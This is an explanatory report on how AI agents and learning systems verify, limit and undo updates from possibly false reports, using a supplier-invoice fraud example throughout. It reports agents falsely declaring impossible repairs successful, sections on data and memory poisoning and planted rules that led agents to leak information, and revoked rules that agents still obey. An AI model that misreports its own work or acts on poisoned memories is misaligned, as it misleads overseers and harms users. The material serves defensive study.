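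Showing where a value came from seems to reduce approvals of unsafe requests, but not eliminate them. With an ordinary prompt, the volunteers approved 55% of unsafe requests. When the prompt also showed the user's original restriction and a log of what the agent had done, they approved 32.5%. When it linked the relevant steps and described their combined effect, they approved 24.2%, though the difference between the last two could be due to chance. People also took about twice as long as with an ordinary prompt, and they approved slightly fewer legitimate requests, 86% instead of 92%.

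Letting people set rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had some participants choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for actions such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. The agent then tried seven actions per person that went beyond its task. About 60% of these (148) went ahead, and participants had personally approved 133 of them. People who decided on each action individually blocked 20 percentage points more.

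Too many prompts can also lead people to stop checking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them, and some users had turned it on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompts didn't show what the action would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust. An adaptive system that learned from those approvals to ask less often could be making a false update.

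Answering an open question is also risky. Motwani's simulated user always knew the right answer, but a real employee might look up the account number in the same fraudulent email and give it to the assistant. The assistant would then store the thief's number as a trusted statement from the user. Under the enforced rules, that statement would never expire and would take priority over the real supplier's next email.

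## How can a system check the world instead of the report?

Independent verification means checking a claim against evidence that the reporter does not control. Suppose a thief posing as a supplier emails a company a new account number. An employee who confirms the number by looking it up in that email has only compared the report with itself. The reporter must not control the evidence, which rules out a bank letter attached to the email, or the route to the evidence, which rules out the phone number in the email's signature. The reporter also must not choose when the system checks, because a false claim can briefly appear true.

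Calling the supplier on a number already on file meets all three conditions. The supplier's finance office gives the answer, the number is older than the notice, and the company decides when to call. Calling the number in the email fails because the thief may pick up the phone.

Official guidance makes the same distinction. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* tells people to look up a company's phone number instead of using one supplied by a possible scammer, and the FBI (2024) recommends verifying any change to account information through a second channel. The NHS Counter Fraud Authority's *Mandate Fraud Quick Guide*, for England's health service, says to use the contact details in existing records. It adds that a fraudster may first ask to change those details and later announce a new bank account. An assistant that stores both in memory should therefore not rely on a recently changed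 phone number to verify a new account.

A call to the right number can still fail to catch a wrong account number. If the assistant reads out a mistyped account number, a busy clerk may say yes without comparing the digits, so asking the supplier to read the number out is safer. If a dishonest employee at the supplier sent the notice and also answers the phone, the assistant is only asking the same person again.

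It is hard to say how much callbacks help in practice. Business email compromise affected 74% of organisations in 2025, according to a survey by the Association for Financial Professionals (AFP, 2026). Trustpair's *AI Fraud Outpaces Human Defenses*, a survey from a company that sells account checks, found that 32% of companies validate suppliers' bank details continuously or in real time, and 13% have no validation process. Trustpair's figures cover validation in general, so they don't show how often companies call suppliers back or how many thefts the calls prevent.

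### Five ways to check

The table lists five kinds of check, roughly from least to most effort. Later checks usually give stronger evidence, but any check is weak if the reporter controls the result.

| Check | In the invoice example | Main cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second source | Ask a colleague who deals with the supplier | A message | The colleague may have read the same email |
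| System of record | Ask the bank who owns the new account | A lookup, if the bank offers one | The record may be old, or may come from reports |
| Fresh measurement | See whether a payment to the old account bounces | A test and some waiting | It shows only what is true at that moment |
| Random audit | Have an accountant call a random sample of suppliers whose details changed | Skilled staff time | It misses most individual errors |
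| Small trial | Pay one small invoice to the new account, then ask the supplier on the old phone number whether it arrived | Delay, and a small loss if the notice is false | The thief's account also accepts payments |

A system of record is the database that an organisation treats as the authority on some fact. Meta's support tool for Instagram lacked a check against such a database when thieves gave it new email addresses. But the database has to get its facts from somewhere else. If a clerk copies account numbers from emails into the supplier register, looking up a number there only returns the number from the email.

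A fresh measurement works best when the change has effects that anyone can observe. Waze, for example, can compare a reported accident with the speed of the next few cars. A supplier's change of bank account is harder to check. A bounced payment to the old account suggests that the supplier has switched, but a successful one shows little, because many firms keep an old account open for months.

A random audit estimates how often a system is wrong, which helps set the odds and thresholds discussed earlier. If an accountant checks 300 randomly chosen updates and finds no false ones, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% are false. The company has to choose the sample, because a reporter who knew which updates the accountant would check could be honest about only those. *BLINDTOCHANGE* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) reports an audit of a language model that was marking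 other models' answers. One author labelled 800 answers without seeing the model's marks and agreed with it on 794.

A small trial needs to measure an outcome that doesn't depend on the original report. OpenAI's A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o didn't meet this condition, because it measured users' approval, which had already helped to skew the training. Similarly, a test payment that goes through shows only that the new account exists.

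### Stored answers that carry their own checks

Most changes happen without notice, so a system that checks only when someone reports a change will miss them. In *When Nothing Announces the Change*, Ren and Zhang (2026) built an agent memory that checks a stored answer each time the agent is about to reuse it.

In their opening example, a user asks an agent to repay a friend for dinner and gives the friend's phone number. The agent looks up the number in the contacts app, finds the matching payment account, sends the money and stores the account for next time. Later the number passes to someone else. An agent with ordinary memory finds its old note, skips the lookup and pays a stranger. The note was accurate when the agent wrote it, so checking its source or wording would not reveal the problem.

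Ren and Zhang's memory stores each answer with a small program that can read the apps' data but can't change them. The program contains a list of lookups, f₁ to fᵣ, and the values they returned when the agent wrote the note, v₁ to vᵣ. If the world is now in state W, the stored answer passes only when

f₁(W) = v₁, f₂(W) = v₂, … and fᵣ(W) = vᵣ

In the dinner example, one lookup finds which contact has the phone number. If the answer differs from the stored result, the agent discards the note and works out the payment again. The lookups take little compute because they don't need a language model.

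The main test covered 700 tasks in simulated apps for music, payments, messages, email and notes. An agent attempted each task six times. In one version nothing changed, and in the other the researchers altered a relevant fact after the third attempt without telling the agent. The table compares the last three attempts in the two versions.

| Memory | Accuracy with no change | Accuracy after a silent change | Actions on the wrong target after the change |
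|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the agent starts afresh each time | 0.724 | 0.689 | 1 |
| Ordinary | 0.834 | 0.184 | 143 |
| With checks | 0.807 | 0.706 | 1 |

The 143 errors included payments and text messages to the wrong people, and occurred in 16.8% of attempts at tasks that required an action. Ordinary memory was the best option while nothing changed, but by far the worst after something changed. The memory with checks also lost some accuracy, but almost never because it reused an old answer. When a check failed, the agent had to solve the task again and often ran out of steps.

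The checks also ignored irrelevant changes. When the researchers changed facts unrelated to the task, such as the details of an uninvolved contact, none of 3,271 checks failed by mistake. In a separate simulation, a cruder check that compared far more data than the answer needed wrongly rejected valid answers 41.3% of the time on one kind of question, often enough to lose much of the benefit of remembering answers.

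### When a check is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that the stored answer is still right. Checking costs C_verify, after which the agent either reuses the answer at cost C_reuse or solves the task again at cost C_solve. Checking first is cheaper than always starting afresh when

C_verify < p · (C_solve − C_reuse)

If solving a problem takes 100 units of effort, reusing an old answer takes 5, and the old answer is still right 80% of the time, then checking it first takes less effort on average than solving the problem again every time, as long as the check takes less than 76 units. A check that takes 10 units is also better than reusing the answer unchecked if acting on an outdated answer would do harm equivalent to more than 145 units. An assistant could therefore skip the check before recommending a song but not before sending a payment.

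Some answers depend on so many facts that checking them saves no work, so it is better to recalculate them. To check a total over a long list, for example, the agent would have to read every entry again, which in the simulation took exactly as much work as recalculating the total.

Deleting notes after a fixed time is simpler than checking them, but it worked less well. Ren and Zhang ran 49 tasks over ten sessions, with changes at irregular times. After the changes, the best expiry rule reached an accuracy of 0.701. An improved version of the memory with checks, which also notified the agent of what had changed, reached 0.891. The shortest expiry time led to 7.5 times as many calls to the language model when nothing relevant was changing.

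### What the stored checks miss

A check can detect a change only in the facts it reads. To verify which song a user has played most, the compact version confirms that the list contains the same songs and that the previous top three still have the same play counts. If a song from further down jumps to first place, the check still passes because none of those values change. Ren and Zhang made such changes in 18 tasks, and the compact checks caught none of them. Reading every song's count caught all 18, but needed about three times as many lookups.

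The researchers wrote the checks for the main test by hand. In another test, a language model wrote them for unfamiliar kinds of task. The software rejected any check that tried to change data or used too many resources. It also rejected any check that made fewer than two lookups, because a program that always answers "yes" would otherwise pass. After the changes, 37 of the remaining checks should have failed, and 34 did. The other three left out a fact that mattered.

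The study tests missed updates more than false reports, because in the main experiment the world changed and nobody reported it. In one test of deliberate falsehoods, the researchers planted wrong answers next to genuine stored facts. The software compares each answer with the stored facts before looking anything up, and it rejected all 16 because they contradicted those facts. If an attacker had made the facts match the false answer, the live lookups could still have exposed the lie. They would fail only if the attacker also chose what to look up and sent them to a page he controlled.

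The basic method also works for false reports because it checks the apps' data rather than what anyone says about them. If a stranger wrote that the friend's phone number now belonged to someone else, the lookup would find the same contact as before and the agent would keep its answer. The invoice assistant could look up a supplier's account number at the bank before each payment. But if its only database were the company's own supplier register, the check would still pass after a supplier really moved its account, until somebody updated the register. It would also pass if a thief had persuaded a clerk to enter his number before the assistant stored its note.

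### Why one look may not be enough

Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) show in *Incident-Arena* how a single test, run honestly, can produce a false report. In their benchmark, AI agents must repair faults in running software, such as a database that rejects new records. For a stress test, they changed one task so that an outside process restored the fault about once a second. No repair could last, and the agents couldn't reach the process to stop it.

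Fu and colleagues gave 17 agents a fault that was deliberately impossible to fix, and the agents had to say whether they had succeeded. Eleven reported that they had fixed it. Each of the 11 had tested its repair by writing to the database, and the write had succeeded in the brief moment before the fault returned. In the ordinary version of the task, all 17 agents repaired the fault and correctly said so. Fu and colleagues treat the result as evidence about their grading system, which rejected all 11 false reports, and not as a measure of how often agents falsely report a repair.

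The test was misleading because of its timing. Suppose the database works half the time. Five tests at random moments would all succeed only about 3% of the time, but five tests made immediately after five attempted repairs could all succeed. Repeating a test therefore helps only if the repetitions don't share the condition that made the first one misleading. For the same reason, the system or its operator should choose when to test, not the person or agent whose work is under review.

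The benchmark's own grading takes longer. It measures the service for three minutes under continuing traffic, then restarts the affected part or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair holds. Across the main experiment's 3,000 attempts, 782 repairs were in place when the agent declared success but didn't survive a restart or the next trigger. Among agents that had carried out every step of the correct repair, those that looked at the system nine or more times afterwards passed 52% of the time, compared with 63% for those that looked fewer than five times. The extra looking didn't necessarily cause the lower pass rate, because an agent that sees signs of trouble has more reason to keep looking.

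### Do agents look without being told?

A check helps only if the agent runs it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, included the Bayeux Tapestry Museum, which was closed until October 2027, in an itinerary for a trip to Normandy. When someone asked directly about the museum, the model searched the web and found that it was closed.

Phukan and colleagues measured this gap with 2,078 recent deaths and 751 cases of people leaving public office. A direct question asked whether the person was still alive or still held the post. An indirect question asked something that depended on that fact, such as whom to invite onto a jury. The researchers kept an indirect question only if the model, without web search, recommended the person who had died or left office in all three attempts. If the model then left that person out after searching, it had probably found the change rather than picked someone else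 by chance.

Phukan and colleagues tested eight models, each at a low and a high level of reasoning effort. When the models used their companies' own search tools, median accuracy on questions about deaths was 40.5 points lower for indirect questions than for direct ones at low effort, and 27.5 points lower at high effort. For questions about people who had left office, the gaps were 18.7 and 15.0 points. They suggest that models check officeholders more readily because offices change hands routinely.

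Most failures happened because the models didn't run a relevant search. The researchers also gave every model the same search tool to see what each one searched for. For deaths, in 13 of 15 combinations of model and effort, at least 75% of failures came from runs with no search that could have revealed the death. More effort helped almost entirely because the models ran more of these searches. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, ran no searches for 23% of the questions about deaths even at high effort, but when it searched at least twice, it was about as accurate as the others. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested, so the size of the gap today is uncertain.

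Verifying everything would take an agent a lot of work. To suggest a list of speakers, for example, it would have to check that each one is alive, willing and free to travel, then check a replacement for each one it rejects. Phukan and colleagues propose choosing checks by how likely a fact is to have changed and how much depends on it. They point out that even this fails for assumptions the agent never thinks of. If a drought has driven the animals out of a wildlife reserve, an agent planning a safari might confirm that the reserve is open and still recommend it.

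In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) studied facts that changed during an agent's task. In one workflow, the location of a clinic session changed after the agent had seen it but before the agent confirmed a booking. Claude Opus 5 booked correctly in none of 16 attempts. When given a reminder to verify the location and a link to the current record, it booked correctly in two of 16 attempts and followed the link in only one. When the confirmation page showed the new location, it succeeded in 15. Each attempt was limited to 48 actions, so showing the location may have helped partly because the agent needed fewer actions if it didn't have to return to the record.

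In another workflow, the limit on an insurance policy changed before the agent approved a claim. Opus 5 looked up the policy again every time and succeeded in all ten attempts without help. Claude Sonnet 5 looked it up again once and succeeded once, but it succeeded nine times when the approval page showed the current policy. Sonnet's improvement was statistically significant in its planned test, but not after a correction for all twelve tests in the paper. Unlike the clinic instructions, the insurance instructions referred to the policy in force at the time of approval, which may have prompted Opus to check.

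These are small experiments in simulated workplaces, but they suggest that developers shouldn't let the agent decide whether to check. Software can fetch the current value and display it just before a payment or booking, much as Ren and Zhang's memory runs its lookups before every reuse. The value must come from an independent record, because a payment page that took the account number from the latest email would make a thief's number look official.

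### When nobody can check

A system that can only judge a report true or false has to guess when it can't get the evidence in time. For example, the supplier might not answer the phone and the bank might refuse to say who owns the account, with the payment due tomorrow.

Hsu, Chi and Everett (2026), in *EA-Graph*, add a third option for coding agents. Their memory records each claim that an agent has verified, such as "this function gives the right price", with a fingerprint of the exact values and code that the agent checked. When a new version of the underlying material arrives, the memory compares the fingerprints and sorts the claims into three groups:

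- unaffected, if everything the claim depends on is the same
- affected, if something has changed and the new content is available to check
- unprovable, if something has changed but the new content is missing

Each fingerprint covers a single entry rather than a whole file. In the test programs, a typical update affected about 17 of 96 functions, but flagging every function that used a changed file would have marked about 88 as suspect.

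The memory also separates whether a claim can be proven from what the system does with the thing the claim describes. In one example, a program uses a discount rate of 0.80 that an agent once verified. An update replaces the rate but doesn't include the new number. The program can no longer be proven correct, but it keeps the 0.80, marked as the last verified value, because deleting it would break working software and inventing a replacement would be worse.

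Hsu and colleagues tested the memory on seven artificial programs in which they had changed some values and withheld others. They scored how well each agent identified the affected and unprovable claims, with 1 as a perfect score. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had a median score of 1.00 with the fingerprints, 0.27 with ordinary written notes and 0.29 with no notes. It did best with the fingerprints on all seven programs. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 1.00, 0.97 and 1.00 in the same three conditions, so the fingerprints had little room to help. Sonnet often worked out what had changed by comparing the new material with the program it was maintaining.

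No agent invented the missing content in any of the 42 sessions, with or without the special memory, so the experiment can't show that an "unprovable" option prevents invention. The option also doesn't ensure that an agent acts sensibly. In one session, the memory correctly listed every suspect claim, but the agent convinced itself that most of them weren't suspect. In another, the agent classified every changed function correctly but then rewrote the program so badly that it failed every test.

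The invoice assistant could use the same three-way distinction. It would keep the old account number as the last verified one, mark the supplier's current account as unprovable, and hold the payment for a person to decide. It would not pay into the old account by default, because the supplier may have closed that account or lost control of it.

Some claims can be confirmed only by the person who makes them, such as a user's statement that they no longer eat meat or that an answer upset them. The assistant can reasonably accept such a claim for that user, because a false one would mostly affect the person who made it. The same claim is much weaker grounds for changing how the assistant treats everyone else.

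Marking a notice "unprovable" creates two risks. If nobody has to resolve the mark, a true notice can wait indefinitely, and the system in effect misses the update. A saboteur could also hold up payments to fifty suppliers by sending notices about them that the company can't check, even if it never accepts a false number. A short hold with a named person and a deadline limits the damage in both cases, though fifty notices at once could still require more calls than that person can make in time.

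## How can a false update be caught, limited and undone?

Some false reports will pass every check. A thief may have taken over the supplier's phone line, or a whole office may have made the same mistake. A system can still test an update where it can do little harm, limit how much the update changes, and keep a way to reverse it.

### From proposal to full release

Suppose a spam filter retrains on users' labels. Its engineers can quarantine new labels for a few days before training on them. They can then test the retrained filter on protected data, meaning messages whose labels users can't influence. Next, they can run it in the background on live mail while the old filter sorts it (shadow running). If the new filter still looks good, they can release it to a small share of users and watch the results before giving it to everyone.

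| Step | False updates it tends to catch | False updates it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | Those that somebody contradicts within days | Those that nobody else can contradict |
| Protected test | Broad damage, such as letting through half of all spam | One false fact that no test question covers |
| Shadow running | Unexpected behaviour on today's mail | Harm that depends on how people react |
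| Small release | Frequent harm that users dislike | Rare harm, and harm that users enjoy |
| Monitoring | Gradual damage that shows up in complaints or errors | Damage that nobody notices or measures |
| Full release | Rare harm, once enough people have met it | Harm that its victims never trace to the update |

Wikipedia shows why a quarantine helps. It publishes snapshots of its pages twice a month, and AI developers train on them. Because the timing is known, someone can insert a falsehood just before a snapshot, and it will stay in the copy even if an editor corrects the page an hour later. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in three other countries, cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. It recommends randomising the order of the snapshots or freezing edits long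 enough for reviewers to check them, though a freeze also delays true corrections.

Protected tests can also become less reliable when they are reused. If developers test fifty versions of a filter on the same messages and keep the best one, it may suit those messages better than it suits real mail. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) therefore asks manufacturers of medical devices that use AI how they will keep test data away from development and what they will do if they use it repeatedly.

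A small trial release can easily miss rare harm. If an update harms one request in 10,000 and the trial covers 5,000 requests, the harm has only a 39% chance of occurring at least once. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 requests, and someone must still notice the harm when it occurs. The trial also needs a measure of success that doesn't depend on the false reports, which OpenAI's trial of GPT-4o lacked.

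### Why an old test can reject a good update

A protected test set records what was right when somebody labelled it. Suppose a filter classifies 960 of 1,000 old test messages correctly. The right answer then changes for 50 of those 960, perhaps because a newsletter that people used to want has begun sending scams. A retrained filter learns the change and treats all the other messages as before. Its score on the old labels is 91%, down from 96% before retraining. On today's labels, it scores 96% and the old filter scores 91%.

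The retrained filter scores 91% on the old test whether the newsletter has become dishonest or is still honest and a rival has falsely reported it. An engineer who rejects any version that scores lower than the last will therefore block the false update but also the true one.

Shadow running makes it easier to tell these cases apart. The two filters disagree on only 50 messages in 1,000, so the engineer can ask an independent expert to examine ten of those. The expert should agree with the new filter each time if the newsletter has changed, and with the old one if it hasn't. The engineer should also check some messages on which the filters agree, because there may be another real change that neither has learned.

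The FDA asks manufacturers how newer data will supplement or replace older data, so that tests reflect current patients and medical practice. But if users supply the new labels, the people who supplied misleading training data can do the same with the test data. It is safer to keep the old test for things that should not have changed and add a small, recent set that independent people have labelled.

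### Limiting how far reports can move a system

Limiting the size of each update reduces the damage from false reports that pass every test, but it also slows adaptation to real change.

Suppose the invoice assistant automatically pays up to $1,000 of a supplier's monthly invoice and holds back anything above that. The supplier reports that its price has doubled and starts sending invoices for $2,000. The assistant raises its limit towards $2,000 by a fixed amount each month. If the new price is real, the supplier receives part of its money late until the limit reaches $2,000. If the supplier is overcharging, the company loses what it pays above $1,000 until an audit stops the overcharging after three payments.

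The table assumes that a dollar paid late costs the company five cents and a dollar overpaid costs it a dollar. The last two columns give the average cost per report.

| Largest monthly rise | Total held back if the price is real | Total overpaid if it is false | Average cost if 90% of reports are true | Average cost if 98% are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 (no effective limit) | $0 | $3,000 | $300 | $60 |
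| $500 | $500 | $2,500 | $273 | $75 |
| $250 | $1,500 | $1,500 | $218 | $104 |
| $100 | $4,500 | $600 | $263 | $233 |

The $250 limit is the cheapest of the four when one report in ten is false. If only one in fifty is false, the company does better with no limit, because the delays cost more than the fraud. The best limit also depends on how soon an audit would find a false report.

A monthly limit does not restrict the total change. A setting that rises by 10% a month doubles in just over seven months, though no single step looks alarming. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the previous version and the original, which would reveal this gradual change. It also suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on what automatic updates can change.

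Attackers who know about a limit have a reason to move slowly, and slow changes may attract less suspicion. According to NSA guidance, gradual changes are more likely to be natural drift and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack. This rule of thumb can fail both ways. A legitimate change can be abrupt, as when a supplier switches banks overnight, and researchers who fed chaff to a network monitor found that their slowest poisoning was the hardest to detect.

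Engineers can also limit how much each reporter contributes to an update, but one person may report from many accounts. Some updates can't happen in small steps. A bank account number is either replaced or not, so the assistant would have to limit payments instead, for example by sending no more than $500 to a new account in the first month.

### Going back to a saved version

Engineers can undo an update by restoring an earlier copy of the model's weights, if they kept one. They can also restore settings from a log of old values. OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o in about a day.

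Restoring an old copy also removes every true update made since. Meta took six weeks to discover the Instagram thefts. If a false update went unnoticed for that long in a model that updates every five hours, as Cursor's can, restoring the last good copy would discard about 200 later versions. To keep what those versions learned correctly, engineers would have to go back to that copy and repeat the later training without the false data. That takes computing time, stored training data and a record of where each item came from. The later data may also need cleaning, because some of it could be users' reactions to answers the false update had distorted.

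### Removing one source from a model

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular training data without retraining the model. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk and colleagues tested whether it could undo poisoning. Across several kinds of attack and model, existing methods often left the harmful behaviour in place, even though they were given the exact data to remove. The researchers concluded that the methods offered limited benefit over retraining.

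Engineers rarely know about every false item. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) manipulated 1% of a training set and then retrained the model without 80% of the manipulated items. The remaining 20% was enough to preserve the harm. One unlearning method could remove a hidden trigger when the researchers had identified only 10% of the bad data, but it made the model less accurate overall. It failed completely when the manipulation confused two categories, which is closer to what false reports do.

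*Delta-Influence* (2024) describes a way to find the remaining items from as little as one example of bad behaviour. The method traces which training data contributed to the behaviour, then retrains the model without that data. This suits a false update discovered through a single complaint.

In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) report better results for models that summarise text. They poisoned between 2.5% and 50% of the training examples, for instance by pairing positive documents with negative summaries or altering important facts. Their method estimates how strongly each example influenced the model, checks the most influential ones for suspicious content, and partly reverses the training on those it selects. On average, it restored 85.3% of the original behaviour with a quarter to a sixth of the computing needed for full retraining. Against attackers who adapted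 to the defence, it restored 78% to 82%.

These models were trained on small, specialised datasets in which each example had a large effect, which may have made the poison easier to find than it would be among millions of ratings. The method could also mistake a true report for poison, because the first accurate examples of a sudden change would probably have a strong influence too. Thota and Nilizadeh tested recovery from poisoning but did not test whether the method preserves accurate reports of a change.

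### Revoked memories that agents still obey

Deleting a false note from an agent's memory looks easier than removing its influence from a model, but many memory systems mark old notes as no longer valid instead of deleting them. Keeping the notes gives auditors a record, but it is safe only if the agent stops using them.

*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested this in five memory systems with nine language models. Each of nine scenarios had an old rule and a current replacement. In one, the old rule let a company send personal data to outside vendors and the new rule forbade it. The agent received an ordinary request, searched its memory and chose what to do, ten times for each combination of scenario and model.

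No system enforced revocation in every case. Graphiti returned revoked rules by default, while mem0 did so only after the researchers switched off a built-in filter. In both, the revoked rule ranked above its replacement in every scenario, perhaps because old rules tended to have more absolute wording. Agents acted on the revoked rule in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%). The rate fell to zero when the memory software filtered out revoked rules before the agent saw them.

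Telling the agent to ignore outdated rules reduced the rate only to 37.2%. The agent received the text of both rules but not the mark showing which was invalid, so it had to guess. A filter that checked the agent's chosen action against current policy reduced the rate to 18.1%, but unlike the agent, it had information about which rules had been revoked.

In another test, the researchers just gave each system text saying that a rule had changed, and the systems often failed to mark the old rule as revoked. Graphiti marked it in four of nine scenarios and Zep in six, but Zep didn't show the mark to the application. The other three systems never recorded the revocation, so the old rule stayed in force despite a true report of change, which is a missed update.

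Even a perfect filter can fail once an agent has acted on the false note. Shen and colleagues let agents record their unsafe decisions in Graphiti, then gave related tasks to new agents with the filter on. When the software saved each decision directly, the new agents acted unsafely in 71.6% of runs on the first task and 83.1% on the third. The filter removed the revoked rule but missed the decision based on it, because that decision was a separate note that looked valid. With Graphiti's usual process for saving notes, which discarded most of these decisions, the rates were 7.5% and 12.8%. To undo a false update, a system has to find every note that came from it, which requires the source records described earlier.

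Having a second agent review the decision helped little when both agents used the same memory. Without the filter, the reviewer made the same unsafe choice in 96.3% of the runs where the first agent had made it, even though the reviewer never saw the first agent's request.

Shen and colleagues also built a guard that looks for contradictory notes and withholds the older one. An early version estimated which note was older from its place in the search results. In one test it withheld the current rule and kept the revoked one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%. The finished version keeps both notes if it can't determine which is newer, but it still treats the newer note as correct, which it was in these scenarios. If a thief emailed a false change to a supplier's account number, the guard would withhold the real number and keep the thief's.

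A request to undo an update is also a report of change, and it may come from a thief who controls the supplier's old account. The assistant therefore needs to verify it as carefully as a new account number.

### Repairs that remove too much

*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example similar to that of the invoice assistant. In May, an agent reads a supplier's document describing a temporary payment procedure valid until 30 June. It saves the payment details but not the end date. In July, it pays an obsolete account unless somebody has removed the outdated rule.

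To test such repairs, the researchers created 310 cases from office work, daily life, coding and science. In each case, the agent started with harmless memories and then encountered malicious content during an ordinary task. If it saved the content, the researchers made two copies of its memory. They gave the agent a new task with one copy to see whether it would do harm, and asked it to repair the other. They tested all 24 combinations of two agent programs, four memory systems and three language models.

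The agents saved the malicious content in 84.2% of cases and caused the intended harm in 50.3%. When asked to repair a poisoned memory, they removed or neutralised the malicious content 86.3% of the time, but kept all the harmless memories they should have kept only 62.5% of the time. They did both in 56.1% of cases. An invoice assistant that failed to keep harmless memories might delete several real account numbers along with a thief's.

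The repair rate depended heavily on the agent program. With the model GPT-5.5 and the memory system A-MEM, OpenClaw repaired 93.3% of poisoned memories without losing anything important, while Hermes repaired 24.0%. Better resistance to attack did not reliably mean better repair. When OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 switched from its own memory system to Mem0-Graph, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 57.1% to 41.0%, but the share of successful repairs stayed at about 87%.

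The repair request used the same neutral wording in every case and didn't identify the bad memory, so a user who could point to it might get better results. The researchers also ran each case only once per combination, and a language model, which agreed with human judges about 91% of the time, did most of the judging.

### Undoing what the system has already done

Correcting the account number in the assistant's memory doesn't recover money already sent. The company also needs a log of which payments used the false number, so that it can cancel pending payments, ask the bank to recall recent ones and pay the real supplier. After the Instagram thefts, Meta likewise had to cancel outstanding password links as well as switch off the faulty tool.

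Some actions can't be reversed. In one of Chen and colleagues' cases, a planted rule led an agent to send information about a home's locks and cameras to an outside repair service. Deleting the rule would stop further messages, but the recipient would still have the information already sent. A system should therefore require more evidence, or a longer wait, before taking an action it can't undo. For example, the assistant could hold the first payment to a new account for three days, though this would also delay payment to every honest supplier that changes banks.

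If an update made a medical device less accurate, restoring the old version would not correct the diagnoses that doctors had already made with the new one. The FDA asks manufacturers whether they will run stored patient data through an updated model, and whether they will tell patients if the results differ in a way that matters.

### What laws and guidance require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is the most directly relevant binding rule, but it covers only high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education. It probably doesn't cover an ordinary invoice assistant. The article requires systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which their own biased outputs influence their future inputs. An agent that learns from its own record of a bad decision is a similar case. The article also requires, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and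 respond to data poisoning.

Deliberately false reports used for training would count as poisoning. Honest mistakes come under a more general duty to make systems resilient to errors, including errors that arise when they interact with people. The article doesn't specifically require a system to act on true reports, though the duty to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy could cover some missed updates.

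These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment now in force has moved the date to 2 December 2027 for many high-risk systems, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For high-risk AI inside regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* noted that the proposed delay left the content of Articles 9 to 15 unchanged.

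FDA's current guidance, issued in August 2025, gives the most detailed account of how to control updates, though it is not binding. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it plans to make, how it will test and release them, and what could go wrong. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

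The December 2024 text recommends that the manufacturer set pass marks in advance and commit to withholding any update that fails them if the manufacturer can't resolve the cause. It also includes questions about what will trigger retraining, how the manufacturer will prevent malicious additions to its data, and whether it has a plan for restoring an earlier version. In one example, a manufacturer wants a patient monitor to give fewer false alarms, but the updated monitor must still detect nearly as many emergencies as the original.

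The guidance covers mistaken labels as well as malicious ones. It includes questions about how certain the "true" diagnoses are and whether the people making them tend to err in the same cases as the device. Its questions about newer data are also relevant to missed updates. But it treats all of these as data quality problems and has no separate procedure for handling someone's claim that the world has changed.

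NSA's guidance is also voluntary. It comes closest to addressing false reports directly, because it covers accidental and deliberate inaccuracies in training data and recommends fact-checking and comparing sources. It says developers need to retest a model whenever it takes in new data or user feedback. It also notes that real change can look like an attack, for example when a merger changes which files employees open.

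It still focuses mainly on the security of datasets. It recommends digital signatures and a permanent log of changes, which can show who altered a record but not whether the record is true. It also proposes adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, if there are only a few. The experiment with false financial news suggests that this may not be enough.

The US standards agency NIST published *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks and defences, in March 2025. It provides shared terms but imposes no duties. It distinguishes poisoning that makes a model worse in general from poisoning that affects chosen inputs or plants a hidden trigger. The taxonomy covers only deliberate attacks, so it includes a spammer's false "not spam" labels but not a clerk's typing error or a true notice that an overcautious system ignores.
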